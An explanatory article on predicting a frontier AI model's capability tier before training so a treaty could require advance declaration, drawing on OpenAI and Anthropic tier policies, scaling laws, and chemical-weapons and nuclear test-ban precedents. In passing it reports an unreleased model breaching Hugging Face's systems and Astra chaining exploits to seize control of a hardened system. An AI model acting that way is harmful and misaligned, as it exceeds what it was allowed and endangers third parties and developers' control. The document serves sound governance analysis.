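# Predicting a Model's Capability Tier Before Training for Advance Treaty Declaration

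## What a developer would have to predict

Predicting a model's capability tier before training means estimating, from the plan for an AI training run, how capable and how dangerous the finished model will be. A capability tier is a band of dangerous or general capability to which a treaty or a company policy attaches duties, such as tighter security. The idea of advance declaration comes from arms control, where states often have to announce certain activities, including some chemical and nuclear ones, before they begin. An AI treaty could require a state to formally declare, before a training run starts, what the run will use and which capability tier the model is likely to reach. This prediction is difficult because a developer chooses a run's inputs in advance but can learn what the model can do only by training and testing it.

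No treaty with such tiers appears to be in force as of early December 2026, though there are drafts and proposals from companies. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Working examples of tiers come from company policies, which the companies write, interpret and revise themselves.

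### From plan to finished model

A training run is the whole process that produces a model. It begins with pre-training, usually the longest stage. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pre-training, it predicts each next piece of a huge collection of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. The loss is the average error of these predictions on text that the developer kept out of training. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly.

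Next, in post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. Along the way they save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that they can test. Post-training can substantially change what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. When OpenAI slowed its work for safety reasons in August 2026, it held back its largest planned RL run, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

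Some of this the developer settles before the start. It knows how many chips it has and how long it means to use them, which fixes the amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total is a simple product:

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's peak operations per second, $u$ is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds. In an invented example, 50,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, perform about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The developer then divides this budget between model size and data. A common rule of thumb for pre-training a standard language model is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text). By this rule, the same budget could train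 a one-trillion-parameter model on roughly 29 trillion tokens.

A developer can state in advance which data mix and post-training techniques it intends to use, but researchers change these during a run when they find something better. Everything else is unknown at the start: the final loss, the test scores, what the model can do with tools, and what a determined user could get out of it.

This division matters for a treaty because outsiders can check the inputs far more easily than the outcome. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the amount and allocation of computation, the location of hardware and the source of training data among what outsiders could verify now or soon. The Board adds that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers.

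### What the tiers measure

OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical, and applies them separately in three categories. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a way to cause such harm that has no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
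|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, carries out the full production cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
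| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI uses two kinds of test when it places a model. It first runs automated evaluations, each with a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can order what it calls deep dives, which are attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a practice known as elicitation, by using the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later do with the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence and recommends a decision,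 so the scores alone don't determine the placement. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the evidence for Astra, which OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, included a test in which the model found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets different thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, which other documents label CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19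 or worse. A model meets this threshold if it could help a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

Anthropic promises less about evidence than OpenAI does. It acknowledges that it cannot say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for analysis and argument instead. For example, according to *CB Threat Models*, a secondary summary, Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could supply specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. Gentic.news reported that Anthropic later judged, in its system card for Claude Mythos and Fable 5, that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet introduced protective measures for both.

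Whether a model will meet these definitions is hard to forecast, partly because they describe what people could do with it, which also depends on the people. Some of the definitions are also hard to confirm when training ends. For example, one of OpenAI's two alternative signs of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Nobody can observe that on the day a run finishes. Even when a model is finished, it may be unclear whether it meets a definition. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its AI research thresholds, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

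The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A declaration would therefore have to name the version of the definition it used. Both companies do make forecasting easier by measuring some kinds of assistance against a fixed past baseline (the tools of 2021 for OpenAI's High tier in biology and chemistry, the best AI models of 2023 for CB-2), so the threshold does not rise each time a rival releases a better model.

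### Why ask before training

A government could wait and test the finished model. It will always learn more from that test than from a forecast, and if the only danger came from public release, a treaty could require the test before release.

But much of the danger arises earlier. Once the parameters exist, someone can steal them. A model can also do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's tiers already reflect these risks. A High model needs suitable security controls during development. A Critical model needs further safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, the framework calls for a halt to further development. The Critical requirements also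 cover models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that tier, so a prediction alone can trigger them, although the framework contains no method for making the prediction.

Astra already existed when OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026, from preliminary results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI then required monitoring of all use of Astra with tools and moved Astra's work into more secure computing environments. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers upgraded them. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors when models are running. A developer that forecast the tier correctly could have built these safeguards first, but one that forecast too high would have spent computation and engineering time on protection it did not need, which gives developers a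 reason to shade their forecasts downwards.

A treaty would add duties that depend even more on timing. Inspectors who want to watch a training run need to know about it before it begins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme, still under discussion among computer scientists, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access. A ban on creating models above some tier depends on timing most of all, because it achieves little if a violation can't be proven until the model exists.

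### The four links of the forecast

To get from the plan to the tier, a developer has to pass through four steps:

$$\text{inputs} \;\rightarrow\; \text{loss} \;\rightarrow\; \text{test scores} \;\rightarrow\; \text{finished system} \;\rightarrow\; \text{tier}$$

Developers predict loss from a training run's inputs using a scaling law, a formula that relates model size, data or computation to loss. They fit it to small runs and extend the curve to the large one. Errors arise because the large run lies outside the measured range, and because its data or methods may differ from those of the small runs.

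The step from loss to test scores is harder, since loss averages over all kinds of text and a test asks for something particular, such as writing working code. How much an error in loss matters depends on how steeply the score changes at that point. If $f$ is the curve that turns loss $L$ into a score $s$, then approximately

$$\delta s \approx |f'(L)| \, \delta L$$

To use invented numbers again, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the score by 2 points where the curve has a slope of 200 points per unit of loss, and by 20 points where the slope is 2,000. A fairly accurate forecast of loss can therefore lead to a forecast of ability that is too inaccurate to use. The curve $f$ is also an estimate, which adds further error.

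The developer would then have to predict the finished system's scores, which post-training, tools and extra time to reason can all raise above the base model's. The loss from pre-training does not capture those gains. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 already faces this problem, because it would set its limits using perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for a loss of $L$, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published values came from its own internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

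Finally, the developer would have to predict the finished system's tier, which depends on both test scores and human judgement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, relays a relevant point from the researcher Luca Righetti. A model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions well is different from enabling a novice to build a weapon. A forecast of low scores is therefore stronger evidence for a low tier than a forecast of high scores is for a high one.

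Errors accumulate along the chain. If a developer had a 90% chance of being right at each link, and the links were independent, it would be right at all four only about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). The links are probably not independent, and two errors can cancel out, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The limited experience so far suggests caution. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin between the model under test and the larger models that might follow it. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It also said that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough prediction. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale,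 but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

### Three forecasts that people confuse

To make this declaration, a developer must forecast which tier the model from one planned training run will reach, given the run's chips, data and methods. Public discussion of AI progress is mostly about how capable the best model in the world will be by some date. That forecast rests on trends across many developers, and it includes runs that nobody has planned yet and methods that nobody has invented. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's policy, computation grows threefold and the efficiency of algorithms also improves threefold over some period, so the effective increase is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would make it roughly 81-fold over the same period. Such figures can help a treaty body estimate when someone will reach a tier, but they are little help in predicting the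 result of a particular country's run, which may use a tenth of the leading developer's computation or an unusually good method.

It is much easier to predict whether a run will exceed a FLOP threshold. The developer multiplies chips by speed by time, as above, and compares the result with the number in the law. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to count pre-training alone or to include the computation that goes into post-training and later use. Once the rule settles that, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the run will go to plan.

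Training compute is easier to predict than capability, and most of the treaty proposals in that review use it as a first filter. But the relationship between the two changes over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical tiers, does not. One proposal in the review, from the campaign group PauseAI, includes expected capabilities in its threshold alongside the size of the run. PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of the threshold may be hard to enforce.

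## How arms agreements treat plans that turn out wrong

States have declared future activities to each other under arms agreements for decades, and some of those forecasts have been wrong. How an agreement treats an error depends largely on whether the state chose the figure it declared, such as how much of a chemical its factories would make, or had to predict it, such as the size of a nuclear explosion.

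### Chemical production, declared a year ahead

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the rules for industrial chemicals that a state could divert to weapons. Schedule 2 lists such chemicals that also have some peaceful uses, including BZ, which incapacitates people, and thiodiglycol, from which a state could make mustard gas. A state must declare any plant site (a factory complex under one operator) that produces, processes or consumes more than a set amount of one of these chemicals in a year. Above ten times that amount, the site is also subject to routine inspection.

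| Schedule 2 chemical | State must declare the site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, marked with an asterisk (BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other part A chemicals (such as amiton) | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Part B (such as thiodiglycol) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds is wide enough that a forecast can be quite wrong without changing a site's status. Suppose a site expects to produce 300 kg of amiton and ends up producing 700 kg. The forecast was wrong by more than a factor of two, but the state had already declared the site, which is still too small for routine inspection. The company only has to report the increase. If the site had expected to produce 980 kg, an error of 3% could have made it subject to routine inspection.

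A site also can't leave the system simply by forecasting low production. Both thresholds apply to actual production in any of the previous three calendar years as well as to the forecast for the coming year, so a site that exceeded them last year remains covered even if it expects to make less.

Each state must submit its forecasts at least 60 days before the calendar year begins. For every chemical above the threshold, it declares how much each site expects to produce, process or consume, along with the timing and purpose. If a site later plans additional activity, the state must declare it at least five days in advance. Within 90 days after the year ends, the state declares the actual amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, therefore receives both a forecast and a result for each site. At the larger sites, its inspectors can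 compare production with the company's records and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals.

The figures come from companies, through a national authority. In the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), officials acknowledge that forecasting the coming year may be extremely difficult for them. The form nevertheless asks for an estimate for each quarter. If the activity turns out to be substantially different, the company makes what the notes call an ad hoc declaration. It should do so when:

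- a declared plant will make an additional Schedule 2 chemical;
- an undeclared plant starts making a chemical from Schedule 3, a separate list, in amounts above that list's threshold;
- the purpose of production changes, or any other detail apart from quantities, names and addresses;
- an increase takes a plant past the inspection threshold;
- the expected annual production of a Schedule 2 chemical rises significantly.

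The quantity rules cover only increases. A company that makes less than it forecast has no specific duty to report the shortfall during the year, although the list ends with a catch-all about changes in a site's plans. This makes sense for a system designed to detect hidden production, since an overestimate only brings a site more attention than it needed. The notes do not define a significant increase, but companies are invited to ask the national authority whether a new declaration is necessary.

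The UK tells companies to report additional activities ten days ahead and attributes this figure to the Convention, but the Convention's text requires only five. The longer period would give officials some time to pass the information on.

Under British law, it is an offence to fail to return the form without a reasonable excuse, or to knowingly give false or misleading information. An honest estimate that turns out to be wrong is not an offence. The form also asks for each plant's production capacity, defined as its theoretical maximum output if it made nothing else. A site's equipment therefore limits how far wrong its forecast can be.

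The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) records that 37 of the 39 states with relevant plant sites met the deadline for their 2025 forecasts on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. For declarations on past activities in 2023, which cover more kinds of facility and more states, only 68 of 88 were on time. These figures don't measure how accurate the forecasts were.

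### A nuclear limit that a test could exceed by accident

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and 150 kilotons equals the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, or roughly ten Hiroshima bombs. The limit applied from 31 March 1976. The two countries did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit.

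The 150-kiloton limit was the result of bargaining. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted. Van der Vink and Paine think the main attraction of 150 was its small effect on the US weapons programme, since outside stations could have monitored any of the three limits.

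A weapon designer chooses a device's materials and geometry and calculates the yield from them. The actual yield depends on how much of the fuel reacts in the tiny fraction of a second before the explosion tears the device apart, so it can differ from the calculated yield, especially for a new design. A state that planned a test just below 150 kilotons could therefore break the treaty without intending to.

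Soviet negotiators raised this problem in the spring of 1974 and suggested an understanding about mistakes, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides discussed it that autumn and again in 1976. They agreed that each would make every effort to comply, and that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The US government added that it would examine every breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. The understanding, later nicknamed the "whoops" clause, was separate from the treaty's articles, but the US government put it on the public record when it sent the treaty to the Senate.

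Nobody specified how large a slight breach could be, and on the American side this was deliberate. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, instructed the US ambassador in Moscow in 1976 not to commit to any permissible size. A published margin of, say, 15 kilotons might have become a new limit of 165. But without a stated margin, neither side could be certain beforehand whether the other would accept a particular overshoot as slight.

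Scowcroft also confirmed that the United States would test at design yields of up to 150 kilotons, which left no margin for error. To see what this implies, let $d$ be the design yield, and suppose that the actual yield scatters around it in proportion, with a spread of $\sigma$. Then the probability of exceeding the limit is

$$P(\text{breach}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(150/d)}{\sigma}\right)$$

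where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a design yield of exactly 150 kilotons the probability is 50%, however good the designers are. Four such tests in a year would produce two breaches on average and use up the whole allowance. With an invented spread of 10%, a state that aimed for 132 kilotons would reduce the probability to about 10% per test. Scowcroft evidently saw the problem, since he repeated an earlier instruction that the next review of the test programme recommend measures to make excess yields less likely.

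### Duties that follow the planned yield

The original treaty already required each side to announce its tests in advance and hold them at designated sites. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol that based inspection and measurement rights on the testing state's planned yield. If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the test site. If it was above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion with instruments near the bomb, use seismic stations inside the testing country, or do both. It could also choose inspection instead of the instruments near the bomb. These rights covered tests held 200 days or more after the treaty entered into force, which gave both sides time to prepare.

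The thresholds were far below the limit. A test planned at 50 kilotons, which would have avoided automatic measurement, would have had to produce three times its planned yield to reach the 150-kiloton limit. As with the chemical thresholds, the negotiators left enough room that ordinary forecasting errors would not take an unmeasured test past the limit.

They also anticipated that a state might declare low yields to avoid measurement. If a state conducted fewer than two tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure two of its largest planned tests. From the sixth year, the minimum fell to one test a year. A state also could not avoid measurement by postponing a smaller test that the other side had chosen to measure, because the right to measure it carried over into the next year and did not count against that year's allowance.

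Raising a test's planned yield could delay the test by months. Suppose a state declared a test at 45 kilotons, the other side decided not to measure it, and the state then raised the planned yield to 60. The other side could change its mind, and if it did, the state had to wait at least 180 days after hearing this before testing, unless the two agreed otherwise. Moving the test by more than one minute of latitude or longitude had the same effect. For a new test site, the wait was 12 months from the time the state supplied a description and map. Under the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, in a text reproduced by FAS, a change that required more extensive verification meant a wait of at least 90 days.

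By contrast, an additional chemical activity requires only five days' notice. OPCW inspectors can visit a factory later and check its records, but a verifier who wants to measure an explosion has to drill a hole and install equipment beforehand. The long delay for nuclear tests also gave a state a reason to declare a test that might exceed 50 kilotons as above that level from the start, whereas an AI developer has an incentive to forecast low.

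### When the measurement is wrong too

The understanding on breaches covered errors in predicting a yield, but the serious disputes were about measuring it. Seismic stations around the world easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons. To estimate its size, analysts first average the strength of the seismic waves across many stations and then convert this magnitude into a yield, using a formula based on earlier explosions of known size:

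$$M = A + B\log_{10} q + b$$

Here $M$ is the magnitude, $q$ is the yield in kilotons, $A$ and $B$ are constants from past tests, and $b$ is a correction for the local geology. Leaving out $b$ multiplies the estimated yield by $10^{b/B}$. Because $b$ is in the exponent, a modest error in it can change the estimated yield substantially.

The United States had seen how large the error could be as early as 1965, when it exploded a device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island and announced a yield of 80 kilotons. The formula based on tests in Nevada gave 300 kilotons, an overestimate by a factor of 3.75, which corresponds to $b/B \approx 0.57$. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the formula associates a fairly weak signal with a large explosion. Alaska lacks this hot rock, so the same energy produces a stronger signal there.

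The main Soviet test sites resembled Alaska more than Nevada in this respect. When both sides began to observe the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests significantly above it, and the Carter administration later protested in private. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre needed to correct its estimates, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This made false alarms more likely near the limit. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine report that all of them are within the scatter expected if every test had complied.

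Van der Vink and Paine were critics of the Reagan and Bush administrations and accuse them of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. This claim about motives is harder to establish than their technical point, which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment supported. It concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well as measurements near the bomb.

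Some of the confusion was over what an error range means. US officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviets could cheat within this range. But a state that exploded 300 kilotons had less than one chance in 40 of getting a reading of 150 or below. It had the same chance of a reading above 600, and it could not know in advance which way the error would go.

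Analysts could also have narrowed the range by combining methods. If $Z$ methods have independent errors and each is accurate to within a factor of $K$, the combined factor is

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. The reduction depends on the methods' errors being independent. Three methods that use the same wrong geological correction would give similar estimates that are all wrong.

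On-site measurement also had problems. The Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX, which used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The administration put its accuracy at a factor of 1.3 for large explosions in familiar rock. However, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the crushing point would shift an estimate near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

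In 1988 the United States invited Soviet scientists to watch CORRTEX measure an American test in Nevada. Press reports put the result at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. US officials insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140. At the claimed accuracy, a reading of 163 could mean a yield of anywhere from about 125 to 212 kilotons, so CORRTEX could not show whether the test had complied.

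The 1974 negotiators had foreseen the need for calibration. Their protocol required each side to share the yields and other data for two past or future tests in each geologically distinct area, but only once the treaty was ratified. Because ratification stalled, the exchange happened only in June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect. Under the 1990 protocol, if one side planned a test with an unusual layout and a yield above 50 kilotons, the other could also require a second, standard test similar in method and size, measure it closely, and use the result to interpret the unusual one.

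### Declaring a facility before its design is final

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, faced a different problem, which was that accurate information from states could arrive too late. The agency needs a facility's design to plan how to monitor it. A rule called Code 3.1, in the detailed arrangements that accompany a state's safeguards agreement, sets the deadline for providing the design. Originally the deadline was 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material, so a state could build most of a plant before it had to tell the agency.

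In the early 1990s the IAEA introduced Modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises its construction, and further information as the design develops. The agency regards the code as binding on states that have accepted it. In a Board text on Iran, the IAEA (2026) stressed that Iran was legally obliged to implement the code and added that it could not unilaterally amend or suspend its safeguards agreement.

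An early declaration is bound to be incomplete, and national rules can allow for this by asking for several versions. The UK government's draft nuclear safeguards regulations (2026) would require three declarations from an operator that changes a facility's purpose, type or capacity. The operator would declare the preliminary design as soon as it has decided on the change, the final design at least 200 days before the conversion starts, and later the facility as built. The regulator would therefore expect differences between the first version and the last.

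The same approach would suit a training run whose data and methods are still under discussion when the developer reserves the chips. The developer could tell a treaty body about the run early without having to present the plan as final. But each IAEA update describes a design that engineers have chosen, so the information becomes more accurate as they make decisions. Settling a training plan narrows the forecast of a model's tier much less.

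### How far the comparison holds

An AI declaration would contain choices as well as predictions. A developer chooses the number of chips and the length of the run, much as a chemical plant's operator chooses how many tonnes to produce, and the hardware limits the run as the plant's equipment limits its output. The chemical rules, with their wide margins, prompt notice of increases and report of the actual amount afterwards, could also work for these figures.

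A model's capability tier is closer to a nuclear yield, because the developer can only predict it. Treating every wrong forecast as a violation would punish honest developers along with dishonest ones. The test ban shows that a treaty can attach duties to a prediction, as long as it discourages low declarations and gives the other side time to respond when the prediction changes.

Nuclear yield, however, is a single physical quantity with a unit. Two governments can argue about whether 160 kilotons is a slight breach of a 150-kiloton limit, but they agree on what ten kilotons means. No such unit measures the distance between OpenAI's High and Critical capability tiers. If a developer declares that a model will be High and it turns out to be Critical, there is no obvious way to tell how large the error was, which complicates any rule that tolerates small errors in AI declarations.

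Weapon designers also had a long record to learn from. Between 1976 and 1990 alone, the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, and both had tested for decades before that. AI developers complete far fewer frontier training runs and often change their methods between them. Even with their testing experience and only one number to estimate, the two governments disagreed for years about whether Soviet tests had complied. Governments arguing about a model's tier could also dispute the choice of capability tests, the tools the model had and the interpretation of the scores. They would have no equivalent of the seismic stations that detect a large explosion from abroad.

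A breach would probably also matter more for models than for underground nuclear tests. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought that a single test over the limit that escaped accurate measurement would give the Soviets little military advantage compared with what the limit denied them. The explosion also destroyed the device, whereas a model that exceeds its declared tier still exists after the training run and could be stolen. One or two accidental breaches a year might be tolerable for underground tests but unacceptable for models near the top tier.

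A nuclear explosion is over before anyone can react to a higher yield than planned, but a large training run can last for months. A developer that tests checkpoints during the run may be able to stop before the model reaches a tier the developer did not declare.

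## Predicting loss and test scores from small trial runs

Until a large run has produced a checkpoint to test, a developer's best evidence about it comes from smaller runs with the same design and data. Extending the trend from these trial runs works well for predicting loss, but researchers disagree about how often it works for test scores.

### The formula for loss

The most widely used formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

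$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The term with $A$ is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the term with $B$ is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly these terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. If $\alpha$ is 0.35, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the $A$ term by a little more than half.

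Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and chose the five constants that best matched the final losses. Their fit had a fault, so the example here uses the corrected constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, derived from the same experiments. Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test its conclusions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

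$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

Over nine tenths of this loss is $E$, which no amount of scale removes. Differences between models show up in the small remainder.

Compute alone does not determine the loss. By the rule $C \approx 6ND$, Chinchilla used about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would use the same amount, but its loss under the formula would be about 2.03. Developers often make this kind of choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers deliberately go far above this ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run. Declaring only a run's FLOP would therefore only partly determine its loss,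 so a state would need to declare model size and the amount of training data separately.

### How far to trust the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give a predicted loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla, 0.053 below the corrected figure. For the invented run described earlier, with one trillion parameters and 29 trillion tokens, the original and corrected constants give 1.788 and 1.874, a gap of 0.086. On a test where the score changes by 200 points per unit of loss, that gap is worth about 17 points. Nobody should use either set of constants for a modern model trained on different data, but the example shows that two curves fitted to largely the same small runs can differ more in their predictions for larger runs.

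The original fit was wrong because the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The paper also printed the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

The early stop also made the results look more precise than they were. The best model size for a compute budget $C$ grows as $C^a$, where $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval for $a$ of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu's team obtained an interval roughly 50 times as wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently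 recovered 115 data points from the published figure and also found that the interval should be more than 40 times as wide. The main conclusion, that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, held in both checks.

A developer could therefore declare a badly overconfident forecast in good faith. Besiroglu and colleagues found the problem by reconstructing 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. A treaty body that received only the formula and the interval could not do this, so it would also need the results of the trial runs.

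Even a correct fit becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes the original runs well when researchers fit it to all of them. When they fit it only to the smaller runs and predicted the larger ones, the errors grew with the gap in computation between the two groups.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

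The best-known public forecast for a leading model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. It used no partial results from the run itself. The curve was simpler than Hoffmann's, because it depended only on computation:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $c$ is the loss that remains at any scale, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants ($b$ is negative). OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It called the prediction highly accurate and published a graph. But it did not state the error as a number or disclose how much computation GPT-4 used, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

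OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks in Python, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. For a group of problems $P$, it fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The pass rate is the chance that the model solves a problem in one attempt, and the left side averages its negative logarithm over the group. This average falls smoothly towards zero as models improve, which makes it easier to extrapolate than the score.

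Two models with different scores can have the same average logarithm of their solve rates. Suppose one model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while another solves both 30% of the time. Their scores are 50% and 30%, but the average logarithm is identical, because $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.3 \times 0.3$. The two measures agree better when the problems in a group are about equally difficult. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It reported very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and almost equally good ones for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

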